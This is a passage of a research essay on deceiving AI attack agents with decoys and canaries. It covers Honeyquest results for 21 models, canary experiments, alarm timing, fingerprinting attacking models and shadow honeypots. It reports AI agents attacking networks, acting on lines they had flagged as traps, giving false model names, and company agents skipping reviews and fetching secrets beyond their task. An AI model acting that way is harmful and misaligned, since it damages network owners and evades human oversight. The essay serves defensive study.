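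CaMeL's design is the closest that AI agents come to the separate channels that protect databases, and it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. However, somebody has to write the policies, and an injected instruction can still corrupt a summary that the user then reads and believes. An attacker's agent is also vulnerable to injected instructions whenever it reads text that a defender has written, and few attackers are likely to accept restrictions like CaMeL's on an agent that has to improvise in an unfamiliar network.

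## Whether AI attackers take the bait

The second premise of the case for planting weaknesses is that AI attackers take bait. The broadest test so far used a questionnaire that researchers in Austria had designed for people.

### The questionnaire

In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how tempting a decoy is without building it and waiting for attackers. They showed participants short pieces of text that an intruder might see while exploring a web application: file listings, .htaccess files (which hold settings for a common type of web server), headers that a server sends with its replies, and lists of requests that an application had made. Participants could mark any line as something they would exploit or as a trap they would avoid, or leave it unmarked.

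Of the 174 texts, 80 were neutral and came mostly from real systems, and 23 contained a sign of a real weakness, such as a very old version number. The other 71 contained a decoy, such as a file called keys.json or a header with a fake developer token, and some of these also contained a real weakness.

The 47 participants were 35 security professionals, most of whom build security products, and 12 people who play in hacking competitions. They knew some of the texts contained traps. They marked a decoy for attack in 37 percent of answers to texts that had one, and recognised it as a trap in 15 percent. They marked the real weakness in 44 percent of answers to the risky texts. But they also marked something for attack in 44 percent of answers to neutral texts, and some said afterwards that they thought it "better [to] mark too much than too little".

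Kahlhofer and colleagues tested for diversion by adding a decoy to texts with a real weakness and comparing each person's answers to the two versions. Without the decoy, 87 of 216 answers (40 percent) marked the real weakness. With it, 68 did (31 percent), a relative fall of 22 percent. Chance would rarely produce a fall this large ($p = 0.0013$).

This test covered only five decoys, and only two had a significant effect on their own. Both were fake headers in server replies, and they cut the chance of marking an outdated version of Apache or PHP by 32 and 27 percent. So there is evidence that decoys distract people, but most of it comes from one kind of text. The test also measured only what people marked in a median time of 19 seconds, and an intruder who misses a weakness at first can come back to it.

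### The same texts, shown to 21 models

In 2026, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security firm Horizon3 gave the questionnaire to 21 AI models. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper based on their preprint *Honeyquest for LLMs*, reports 10,962 answers, or three per model for each of the 174 texts. The models marked the decoy for attack 78.5 percent of the time, about twice as often as people did. They also found the real weaknesses more often, in 77.6 percent of cases compared with 44 percent for people.

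| Where the decoy was | Models attacked it | People attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| File listing | 82% | 42% |
| .htaccess file | 87% | 54% |
| Headers of a server's reply | 84% | 36% |
| Requests made by the application | 70% | 30% |
| All decoys | 78.5% | 37% |

Models took every type of bait more often than people did. The ratio of the models' attack rate to people's was smallest for .htaccess files, where people also attacked more than half of the decoys. Models most often attacked obvious bait, such as files that seem to hold passwords or keys, at rates of 83 to 100 percent. The white paper therefore advises defenders to make bait conspicuous and plant it everywhere.

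The white paper supports this advice with a comparison that seems to be a mistake. It says people *recognise* the same obvious bait 46 to 66 percent of the time. In the original study, people *attacked* passwords.txt 46 percent of the time and a private key file 66 percent of the time, with two similar files in between. So people go for obvious bait too, and more often than for the average decoy. The contrast is still partly true, because people marked passwords.txt as a trap in about half of their answers.

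The models attacked decoys and real weaknesses at almost the same rate (78.5 and 77.6 percent), while people attacked real weaknesses significantly more often than decoys. One possible reason is that the decoys were too similar to real weaknesses for anyone to tell them apart reliably from a few lines of text. Kahlhofer and colleagues concede that telling them apart is often impossible without knowing how the system works. The other possible reason is that models mark nearly everything that looks interesting. The models' answers to the neutral texts would help settle this, but the white paper gives no figure to compare with the 44 percent for people.

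A test on a different task gives some evidence of over-marking. Amazon tested 12 models on code that looks dangerous but that another control makes safe, and the models often called it vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026). The test exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary code, because Amazon had dropped the samples that models found easy. The result is still consistent with models reacting to a suspicious pattern without checking whether it can be exploited.

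Over-marking weakens the claim that models are especially gullible, but not the claim that decoys make good alarms.

### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

Models usually attacked decoys even when their written reasoning identified them as traps, which the white paper calls the recognition–action gap. They attacked in 73.4 percent of these cases and avoided the trap in 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98 percent of its reasoning and attacked 73 percent of the decoys, while Llama 4 Maverick named one in only 10 percent and attacked 68 percent.

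Prinos and colleagues conclude that recognising traps is essentially unrelated to avoiding them, citing a rank correlation of +0.08 ($p = 0.73$). That p-value fits a comparison of 21 data points, which suggests one for each model. If so, models that often name traps take about as much bait as models that rarely do. With so few points, the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship in either direction. It also doesn't show whether a given model is less likely to attack a line that it has just called a trap.

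The other figures suggest that suspicion deters models slightly. Models attacked 78.5 percent of the decoys overall and 73.4 percent when they had named a trap. If both figures cover the same decoys and the models named a trap half of the time, they must have attacked about 84 percent of the rest. Suspicion would then lower the attack rate by about ten points.

It also matters what counts as recognising a trap. The white paper has a diagram in which a model calls passwords.txt an obvious honeypot and then marks it for attack, which is exactly the behaviour in question. The three longer quotations, from named models, are less clear:

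- Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a planted parameter after writing that nothing in the text looked like deliberate bait, so it had not recognised the trap at all.
- Kimi K2.5 called lines 11 and 12 honeypot-style canaries and then attacked a decoy on line 10. It was suspicious of different lines from the one it attacked.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the version number "Apache/1.0.3" while noting that it might be a honeypot. In the original study, that line is one of the real weaknesses, so marking it was correct.

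If the 73.4 percent includes many answers like Kimi's, the gap is smaller than it sounds.

Attacking a suspected trap can also be perfectly sensible. Suppose an attacker thinks that a line is a trap with probability $q$. A real weakness is worth $V$, touching a trap costs $L$, and the attempt itself costs $c$. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$(1-q)V - qL - c > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{V-c}{V+L}.$$

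In the questionnaire, marking a weakness took no effort and set off no alarm, so $c$ and $L$ were both zero and the limit on $q$ was 1. A model that was 90 percent sure a weakness was a trap still had nothing to lose by marking it. If the loss from being caught equals the value of the weakness, and an attempt still takes no effort, the limit falls to one half. If the loss is nine times that value, the attacker should avoid anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being a trap.

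The human participants faced no penalty for wrong marks either, but four of them reported an urge to get the answers right and avoid mistakes. They may have behaved as if $L$ were above zero while the models did not, which would explain part of the difference between 37 and 78.5 percent even if the humans and the models were equally gullible.

Slobodan Manić, of the publication No Hacks, had nine models choose presents from invented online shopping catalogues, in which one offer was sometimes an obvious fake with a perfect rating and a price far below the others. The models could buy only one item, so taking the fake meant giving up a real one. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) reports that they called the fake suspicious in 315 cases and still bought it in 137 of them, or 43 percent. That is well below 73 percent, though the models and the task were different.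 Models bought the fake 19 percent of the time when the user stated no preference and 53 percent when the user asked for the best value. Horizon3 used one fixed prompt, so its study cannot show how much the instructions given to an AI attacker would change the result.

The gap also appears in agents that use tools and can be harmed by what they run. In a test by the security firm NebuSec in November 2026, attack agents noted that running code from their target was dangerous, but ran it anyway to reach their goal, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. Several agents worked in parallel, and sometimes one opened a file after another had recorded a warning about it. A trap can therefore work on such a system even if one agent recognises and avoids it.

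Snehal Antani, Horizon3's chief executive, has offered two explanations for the gap. In *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, he told Kantrowitz that models are greedy and commit too early to a promising path. He told The Straits Times that models learn about hacking from public material, and that they open files with fake login details because that is what they remember from training. The second explanation is plausible, since a password file in a training exercise is usually meant to be found. But the questionnaire doesn't test either explanation, and because marking a line carries no penalty, a model could mark every promising line without being especially greedy.

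The high recognition rates may not carry over to real attacks, either. The questionnaire offers the option of marking each line as a trap, which is a hint to look for traps. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, had three smaller models scan live networks that contained well-known honeypots and classify each service. The models identified 19 percent of the honeypots without a hint and 97 percent when the prompt explained the known signs of a honeypot. The same evidence was available both times, so without the hint the models had mostly failed to interpret it as deception. An agent may therefore take the bait unless it has such a hint, in which case it may skip the honeypot. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attack agents can do this.

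### Do more capable models take less bait?

The white paper answers no, because all 21 models took more bait than people did and some of the strongest models were among the worst. The figures for individual models are less conclusive. Here they are by developer, with each developer's models roughly in order of release.

| Developer | Share of decoys attacked |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 92%; Opus 4.6: 92%; Sonnet 4.6: 92%; Opus 4.7: 77%; Opus 4.8: 73% |
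| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 120B: 79%; GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B: 87%; GPT-5.4: 82%; GPT-5.5: 72% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking: 61%; Kimi K2.5: 92% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 84%; V3.2: 73% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B: 77%; Qwen3-235B: 66%; Qwen3-Coder 480B: 82% |
| Meta, Mistral, Nvidia | Llama 4 Maverick: 68%; Devstral 2: 86%; Nemotron 3 Super: 82% |
| Small models trained for security work | WhiteRabbitNeo 2 8B: 72%; Foundation-Sec 8B: 63% |

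Anthropic's Opus models took the bait less often with each version, and GPT-5.5 took it ten percentage points less often than GPT-5.4. Moonshot's newer Kimi model, however, took it far more often than the older one. Each model gave about 213 answers to texts with decoys (71 texts, three times each), so a rate of 75 percent is uncertain by at least six points either way. The 15-point fall from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is therefore probably not due to chance, though the difference between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could be.

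The models with the lowest rates are a mixed group, and models can score low for different reasons. A weak model may overlook the bait, as Llama 4 Maverick perhaps did, since it rarely mentioned traps. A strong model may notice the bait and sometimes decide against it. Each model's success with real weaknesses would help distinguish these cases. If a model takes less bait than its predecessor but finds just as many real weaknesses, it has become better at telling them apart. If it also finds fewer real weaknesses, it has only become less observant or more cautious. The white paper reports success with real weaknesses only as an average across all models, 77.6 percent.

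My best guess is that the rate at which models take bait rises and then falls over successive versions, but a few versions from two companies are thin evidence. The shopping experiment, which used a later generation of models, is at least consistent with the fall. Claude Opus 5.5 never bought the fake in 360 attempts, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 bought it 216 times. A model that rejects an implausible bargain may still take a planted password, which looks like many real ones. Still, a defender should not expect the newest models to take bait 78.5 percent of the time just because the models of early 2026 did.

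### An alarm that does not distract

Adding a decoy cut people's chance of marking the real weakness by 22 percent. The models' chance rose by 9.9 percent, a change that Prinos and colleagues could not distinguish from no effect. The models typically marked both the decoy and the real weakness, so, like Spitzner's worm, they fell for the decoy but were not distracted by it.

Attention is a likelier reason than parallel work for an AI attacker finding both the bait and the real weakness. A person skims the text, stops at something interesting and moves on, while a model reads thirty lines and can comment on every one. The white paper attributes the result to parallel work, but no agents worked in parallel in this study, where a model read one text and returned one set of marks. People could also mark both lines, yet they still missed weaknesses. The model's advantage probably carries over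 to real attacks.

The questionnaire did not require models to act on the lines they marked. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the preprint, points out that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory, and that the questions covered only the exploration stage of an attack. In a real intrusion, an agent has to follow up each marked line by logging in, looking around, interpreting errors and deciding whether to go on, which uses up time and computing budget. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) starts from this problem, that an attacker with a limited budget may spend much of it on fake machines and must decide which ones deserve more effort. A decoy could therefore delay an agent even if it had noticed the real weakness from the start. The questionnaire could not have detected such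 a delay, so its null result leaves open whether decoys divert attackers. *AgentTrap* (2026) argues that fixed decoys may not hold an agent for long because they cannot adapt to what it does.

An alarm needs only one touch, and a defender can get one without a bait rate as high as 78.5 percent. If an attacker comes across $n$ decoys and touches each independently with probability $b$, the chance of at least one alarm is

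$$1 - (1-b)^n.$$

At the models' average rate, three decoys give a 99 percent chance that an attacker takes at least one. At the human rate of 37 percent, three decoys give a 75 percent chance and ten give 99 percent. If newer models become as wary as people, a defender can therefore compensate by adding decoys, as long as they are cheap. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that an attacker responds to each decoy independently, and an attacker who learns to recognise one will probably recognise others like it.

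Agents with tools have set off such alarms in practice. The security firm Tracebit ran agents based on five models in an imitation of a company's cloud environment, and the canaries raised an alert in every case, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). This removes the main doubt about the questionnaire, at least for alarms, because the agents had to act on the bait and not just mark it. However, in another experiment, which repeated an earlier study of human attackers, Tracebit found that merely warning agents about decoys made them less successful. hrbrmstr considers the conflict between this and Horizon3's results the most interesting open question in the preprint.

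Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Tracebit sells canaries, and Horizon3 sells automated security testing and decoys. Horizon3 raised $250 million in August 2026 and promotes the white paper on a web page that also invites readers to a product demonstration. There is no sign that the white paper's counts are wrong, but its presentation favours decoys. It claims that every model did worse than "the best human attackers", although the human figure of 37 percent is the average for all 47 participants. In the interview with Kantrowitz, which Horizon3 sponsored, Antani said that AI clicks on decoys 92 percent of the time, but that is the rate for only the four models that took the most bait.

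Contact with a decoy is also slightly less conclusive evidence of an attack now that companies run their own AI agents. In one run in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a legitimate agent that already had a valid key used the planted one instead and set off the alarm. These rates apply only when an attacker needs the bait. When an attacking agent in the same study could reach a real leaked key, it used that and ignored every decoy.

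## What decoys add once the real weakness is closed

An agent that can reach a real leaked key doesn't need a decoy. To test what a decoy adds once that key is gone, Ghifiardi built a small web service and compared three versions: one with the leak open, one with it closed, and one with a canary in its place. The service holds invented records and releases them to any client with a valid key. In the open version, a debugging page shows the real key to anyone who requests it. The attacker is a language model that can request pages and submit keys but can't run code on the server or reach the internet.

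### One leak, sixty sessions

The agent that ignored every decoy was tested in an exploratory round, before Ghifiardi closed the leak. The site also had two decoys, a backup file containing a canary key and an outdated internal interface that the site's own index files advertised. In one version, this interface led to an endless series of further pages. A small model, with 9.7 billion parameters, attacked each of the two versions once. Both times it read the debugging page, took the real key and had the records after six requests, in about a minute. The two sessions used the same random seed and exactly the same number of tokens, so they are probably closer to one observation than to two. In a third session, without decoys, the model found the key but requested the records at the wrong address until its time ran out. Three sessions are too few to estimate how often agents skip decoys, but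 they show that an agent can skip all of them.

For the main experiment, Ghifiardi used an even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and ran 20 sessions against each version. If a client used the canary key, a gateway in front of the service blocked that client for 15 minutes.

| Version | Debugging page | Sessions with records stolen | Sessions with attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
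| Hardened | Returns "not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with a canary | Shows the canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one session where the canary raised no alarm, the model read the page but submitted a different key, which the service rejected. It then kept requesting a page that did not exist until it ran out of turns.

Ghifiardi matched the sessions in sets of three, one per version, with the same task and random seed. In all 20 sets, the model stole the records from the baseline and failed against the version with the canary. If the protection made no difference, 20 results in the same direction would have a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^{20}$, or about two in a million. The two protected versions had the same outcome in every set. Closing the leak therefore accounts for all the prevention in the experiment, and the canary added detection.

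The experiment could hardly have come out otherwise, though. The service had one weakness, and once Ghifiardi closed it there was nothing left for a canary to prevent. Suppose that after repair the attacker still has a working route with probability $u$, touches a decoy on the way with probability $d$, and meets a response in time with probability $r$. If these are independent, the chance that the attack succeeds is

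$$u(1 - dr).$$

In the lab $u$ was zero, so the result would have been zero regardless of $d$ and $r$. With invented values of $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, decoys remove 40 percent of the remaining risk. If an unrepaired system is always compromised ($u = 1$), decoys alone reduce the risk to 60 percent. If repair alone reduces it to 30 percent, adding decoys lowers it to 18 percent. So the better the repair, the fewer attacks are left for decoys to stop.

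Real networks may have a $u$ well above zero even after serious hardening. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute built with strong controls and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, starting without any login, took over its research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on each machine. However, one Windows credential protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against misuse. Even so, this network was closer to the hardened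 version in Ghifiardi's table than most companies' networks are. Nobody was monitoring it, so the test gives no values for $d$ or $r$.

Ghifiardi's third study comes closest to showing a decoy stop an attacker who has a working route. On a rented cloud server, a script gave the attacking client a valid key, which hardening around the debugging page would not have blocked. The client used the key successfully, then logged in to a honeypot running OpenCanary, a free program that imitates common services and reports any login. The gateway refused the client's next use of the key, at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client had all 100 of its requests answered. Because a script performed every step, the study shows how well the response can work but not whether an agent would have touched the honeypot.

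The gateway also had to reject false alerts, because an attacker who could forge one could have legitimate clients cut off. It accepted an alert only if it came from the honeypot's verified address, had a valid signature, was no more than 30 seconds old and was not a repeat. In the test, it rejected a forged alert from the attacking client.

These tests used one mock service and small models. The instructions for the 60 sessions included the addresses of both the debugging page and the records, so the sessions measured whether a model would use a leak it had been told about, which is easier than finding one. Zero thefts in 20 sessions is also compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16 percent. A larger model might try things that the 4-billion-parameter model did not, in which case both protected versions could do worse and the canary might help.

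### Bait on the path and bait beside it

Moving the bait seems to explain why one agent ignored every decoy and another used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their rates aren't comparable. An agent stops looking once it finds what it needs to reach its goal. In the exploratory sessions, the debugging page supplied a working key, so the agent had no reason to open a backup file. In the main experiment, the canary was the only key available. This also helps to explain the high rates of contact in Horizon3's questionnaire, where marking one line did not complete the task.

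A simple model gives an idea of the odds for bait beside the path. Suppose an agent checks one real leak and $m$ decoys in random order, finds them all equally attractive, and stops when a key works. It comes to the real leak first, and raises no alarm, with probability

$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With two decoys, as in the exploratory round, an agent that searches in random order has a one in three chance of finding the real key first, so the agent may have missed the decoys by luck. Adding decoys lowers that chance, which is why a lot of them can make up for poor placement, as long as the agent has no quicker way to find the real leak. In practice the order is unlikely to be random, because a debugging page that displays keys is an obvious place to look.

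Repair and deception help each other here. While the real leak is open, attackers can use it instead of the decoys, and the agents most likely to do harm are the ones that never touch a decoy. Closing the leak removes that option, and its old address is a good place for a canary, since an attacker may already know it from an earlier visit. A defender who plants decoys but leaves the leak open gets less prevention and fewer alarms than one who also closes it.

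To place this kind of bait, the defender has to know the attacker's path, which is trivial for a leak that has just been closed. With an undiscovered flaw, the defender can't place anything at the point of entry, but can still predict some of what an intruder will need afterwards, such as passwords for other machines, a list of internal services, or access to backups. Canaries in those places cover most routes, whichever flaw let the attacker in. They miss an agent that lands directly on the machine it wants, because it needs none of these things.

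### How many alarms are real

The drawback of bait on the path is that legitimate clients may use the same path. Ghifiardi's fourth study set groups of attacking agents against the service and added one legitimate agent. The legitimate agent used the planted key although it already had a valid one, and the gateway cut it off. In a different run, a legitimate agent driven by another model saw the bait but didn't use it.

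Even a few such agents would make the alarm much less useful, because attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in general in 1999. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are hostile (all the numbers in this example are invented). An ordinary detector catches 9 of the 10 but also raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of innocent sessions, or about 1,000 of them. A decoy catches only 6 of the 10 but raises just one false alarm, perhaps because an employee was curious about an odd file.

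| Source of alerts | Attackers found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Decoy | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Decoy, when 50 legitimate AI agents also touch it | 6 | 51 | 11% |

The last row assumes that only fifty of the company's own agents take the bait in a million sessions. If the company's agents account for 5,000 of those sessions, that is one in a hundred. Nobody has measured this rate in ordinary work. The rates are far higher for models hunting for weaknesses, but those models were instructed to hunt.

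How much the last row matters depends on what happens after an alert. A security team can review 57 alerts, even if most turn out to be harmless, and would much prefer that to the detector's 1,009. Software that cuts off every client that touches a decoy would shut out 51 legitimate clients to stop 6 attackers. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating a touch as strong evidence but not proof, and prefers narrow, easily reversed responses such as the 15-minute block. A short block barely disrupts a legitimate agent, and although an attacker can wait it out, it gives someone 15 minutes to investigate.

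It is also debatable whether these are false alarms. When a company's own agent touches a decoy, the alert doesn't reveal an intruder, but it may reveal a real problem with the agent. A company would probably want to know that one of its agents has picked up a key nobody gave it. *Cyber security*, Miller's opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, describes what the AI-monitoring company HelmGuard found when it began watching its own agents: they skipped required reviews, changed colleagues' code, and in one case tried to fetch secrets from live systems. None of it was malicious, and all of it happened 50 to 100 steps into a task. HelmGuard has an interest in making such behaviour sound common. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also started out as an authorised workload, inside OpenAI, and an early alarm about them would have been very useful.

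### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm prevents harm only if there is still time to act on it. Measured from the moment the attacker gets in, the condition is

$$t_{\text{touch}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{goal}},$$

where $t_{\text{touch}}$ is the time until the attacker touches a decoy, $t_{\text{respond}}$ the time from the alarm until the defender has blocked the attack, and $t_{\text{goal}}$ the time the attacker needs to reach the goal.

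Published attack times differ enormously. In the Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4, as Help Net Security reports. The Straits Times cites a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a human attacker had a leading model breach a company's network by itself in under 10 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* covers a test by another security company, Cato Networks, in July 2026. There GPT-5.5 gained administrator rights over a simulated office network in about 40 minutes, helped by what Cato had learned in six earlier scenarios. If a security team needs half an hour to react, these times leave very different margins:

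| Attack | Time to goal | Latest touch that still leaves 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 42.6 hours | 42.1 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 15.4 hours | 14.9 hours |
| Palo Alto Networks' case | Under 10 hours | Under 9.5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, Cato Networks' test | About 40 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Small model, Ghifiardi's open leak | About 1 minute | None |

In the first three cases, a decoy could work even if the attacker found it late, and people could handle the response. In the last two, only software is fast enough to respond. The Zero Energy figures are medians, so half of the runs were faster. The models also began further inside the network than AISI had intended, so an attack from outside would presumably have taken longer.

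Once an automated response takes a fraction of a second, a defender gains more by moving decoys earlier on the attacker's path than by speeding up the response. Ghifiardi's gateway took about a third of a second to respond. In one of the runs with several agents, the three attackers that used the canary did so 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service showed it to them, so nearly all of the delay came before the alarm. In the exploratory round, the agent had taken about as long to get all the records through the open leak.

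Criminal intrusions in general also leave defenders little time. Voice&Data's *CrowdStrike report warns of AI-driven threat surge* puts the average "breakout time" in 2025, the time from first access until the intruder moves to another system, at 29 minutes. The fastest took 27 seconds. A team that needs half an hour to respond will usually find the intruder already on a second machine. However, the intruder has often not reached the goal by then, and much of the harm in an intrusion builds up gradually. A thief who copies files for a whole weekend does less damage if somebody stops the copying on Saturday. The condition is too strict for harm of this kind, since a late alarm still reduces the damage.

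The models in Zero Energy faced no defenders. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's statement that a real attacker would also have to "avoid or outpace" any detection or security team. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results aren't evidence that it couldn't, either, because the simulation didn't test evasion. An agent that expects defenders may work more quietly, which lengthens $t_{\text{goal}}$, or may rush, which shortens $t_{\text{goal}}$ but probably makes the agent clumsier.

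### After the first break-in

Tests by the Singaporean security company Ensign InfoSecurity suggest that defenders have the most time after an attacker has broken in. Ensign screened more than 150 models and gave the 10 it selected the same eight goals, one after another, as JawaPos reported in *AI Canggih kini Bisa Jalankan Serangan Siber, Biaya jadi Senjata Baru Hacker*. All 10 broke in, which Ensign called a trivial task. After that, at least half struggled to steal logins and move between systems consistently, according to The Straits Times.

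This especially helps canary credentials. An agent that fails to find a working login keeps looking, and each attempt is another chance for it to use a planted one. The agent then spends most of the attack in the stage canaries are designed for, so $t_{\text{touch}}$ tends to be short compared with $t_{\text{goal}}$.

The advantage may not last. Even in Ensign's tests, the three best models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, had high success rates on seven of the eight goals. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy in those tests, but two models released only months later solved it every time. Between those two, the median time fell by almost two thirds and the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168. A defender who faces mostly cheaper or older models can still count on some fumbling after the break-in. It would be safer to assume that the best models need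 few attempts, and to have the response ready before the first one.

### Several agents at once

With parallel agents, the timing condition applies to the whole group. The attack succeeds as soon as one agent reaches the goal, and the alarm goes off as soon as any agent touches a decoy. Both happen earlier than they would with a single agent. Whether this favours the defender depends on how much the response covers.

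Ghifiardi's gateway cut off only agents that had used the canary. In the run with the three captured agents, it refused 58 of their later requests, while the other agents kept their access. None of the others got the records, but the canary had little to do with this, because all 90 of the group's export attempts used an address that did not exist. In another run, no agent used the canary, because six agents shared one computer and managed about five turns each before time ran out.

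Removing only the agent that touches a decoy would often fail against more capable agents. Suppose ten agents attack, each able to reach the goal and each with an 80 percent chance of touching a decoy first. If they act independently, the defender stops all ten with a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. The defender could instead lock the records for everyone at the first touch. One early touch would then be enough to stop the attack, but every legitimate client would also lose access. Removing agents individually works even less well if they share notes, since an agent that loses access can warn the rest about the decoys.

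A defender could also block everything connected with the agent that touched the decoy, such as clients using the same account, stolen key or network address. This works if the attacker has carelessly let its agents share these. Ghifiardi's agents each had a separate identity, which made it easy to spare the legitimate one. A well-equipped attacker would also want separate identities, so that blocking one agent would not block the others.

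### Identifying the attacker's software

If an agent interacts with a decoy for a while, the defender can learn about the agent as well as detect it. *Say Shibboleth* shows how to work out which language model is attacking and which harness it runs in. The harness is the program that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. A defender can use this information to connect incidents that involved the same model and harness, and to test its defences against the ones attackers actually use. The information doesn't identify the person behind the attack, since anyone can use the same combination.

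The defender sees only the agent's requests and can't question the model directly, so the traps require information before the agent can proceed. One trap imitates a server that issues access keys for a set of electrical substations. It uses MCP, a standard protocol for connecting agents to tools, and opens a session only if the client states which model it runs on. Many agents first give a false name, usually that of an older model. Thirteen of the 15 models in the study gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point, though that model is no longer in service. The trap rejects such names and asks again. The researchers then take the first properly formed name that isn't on their list of common fakes, which identifies the model in 84 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the trap.

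A second method identifies the model behind an agent from its writing. Before the server releases a key, the agent has to write documents of the kind a cautious company would require. In one recorded run, Kimi K3 wrote a log entry, a description of the change, a list of safety checks it claimed to have made, a notice to the control room and a plan for undoing the change. It got its first set of keys after 62 seconds, and for the next substation it submitted the same texts with the name changed. The researchers count how often each sequence of two to five characters occurs in these texts, give less weight to sequences that are common everywhere, and look for the known model with the most similar profile. With a harness or type of task that the classifier had not seen before, this picks the right model in 36 to 54 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for guessing among 15 models. Accuracy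 reaches 90 to 92 percent when the classifier uses the stated name first and relies on the writing only if there is no valid name.

The trap for the harness identifies it from its behaviour, without asking the agent questions. It shows the agent three passwords and keys in different formats, because some harnesses shorten secrets to hide them from their own model. Hermes Agent, for instance, keeps the first six and last four characters of certain keys, so if a key comes back in that form, the harness is probably Hermes Agent. The trap also delays one reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness stops waiting, and checks whether it sends several requests at once or one after another. Rules based on these behaviours picked the right harness out of four candidates in 92 percent of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't separate the effects of that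 harness from those of the model.

Asking for the name as part of the protocol also worked much better than planting an instruction to reveal it. The planted instruction never produced a true name in 30 runs. A small deployment on the internet has since recorded real attack attempts, including one from a model and harness not in the study.

An attacker can tell the agent to give a false model name. When the researchers tried this with six models, the agents gave the prescribed name in 92 percent of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95 to 8 percent. Their remedy is to believe a stated name only if they have a writing profile for that model, and otherwise to identify the model from its writing. This brings accuracy back to 79 percent. But all three false names in the test belonged to models without a profile, so an attacker who chose the name of a profiled model would get past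 the remedy. The defender could check every stated name against the writing, but would then misidentify some agents that told the truth.

Fingerprints might also help with the 50 legitimate agents in the false-alarm example. Suppose these agents all run on one model that the company knows, and the attackers use others. The company could then investigate only touches that don't appear to come from its own model. With 90 percent accuracy, it would wrongly investigate about 5 of its own agents, along with the one innocent session from before and the 6 attackers. Half of the remaining alerts would be real, instead of 11 percent. However, the company would miss an attacker who used the same model or imitated it well enough.

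## Moving an attacker from the real system to a copy

When a gateway cuts off an agent, its operator knows that the defender has noticed and can send another agent under a new identity. A defender can avoid this by keeping the connection open and moving the agent to a copy of the service, where it can keep working without reaching anything real. If this works, it diverts the agent from the real system, which bait alone did not do in Horizon3's questionnaire, where models marked the real weakness along with the decoy.

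Three systems from 2026 try to divert AI attackers from real flaws in web applications. The idea of sending a suspected attacker to a copy of the system is much older.

### Shadow honeypots and honey-patches

An anomaly detector is a program that flags unusual traffic. A sensitive detector catches more attacks but also flags many ordinary requests, so a defender who blocks everything it flags turns away customers. In *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*, Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues (2005) proposed sending flagged requests to a "shadow", a second version of the same program, instead of blocking them. The shadow shares all its data with the normal version but contains extra checks that make it slower.

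The prototype checks for one kind of attack, in which a request makes the program write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The shadow surrounds each of these areas with protected memory, so the first write outside it causes a fault. The operating system then restores the program's memory to its state before the request, and a filter can block similar requests in future. If there is no fault, the customer gets the normal answer after a slight delay. On the Apache web server, the extra checks reduced speed by about 20 percent, but the shadow could still handle around 1,300 requests a second.

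This design involves little deception, since the attack just fails. It also can't undo changes that a request has already made on another machine, such as a remote database. But it lets the defender act on a weak suspicion, because an innocent customer sent to the shadow still gets served.

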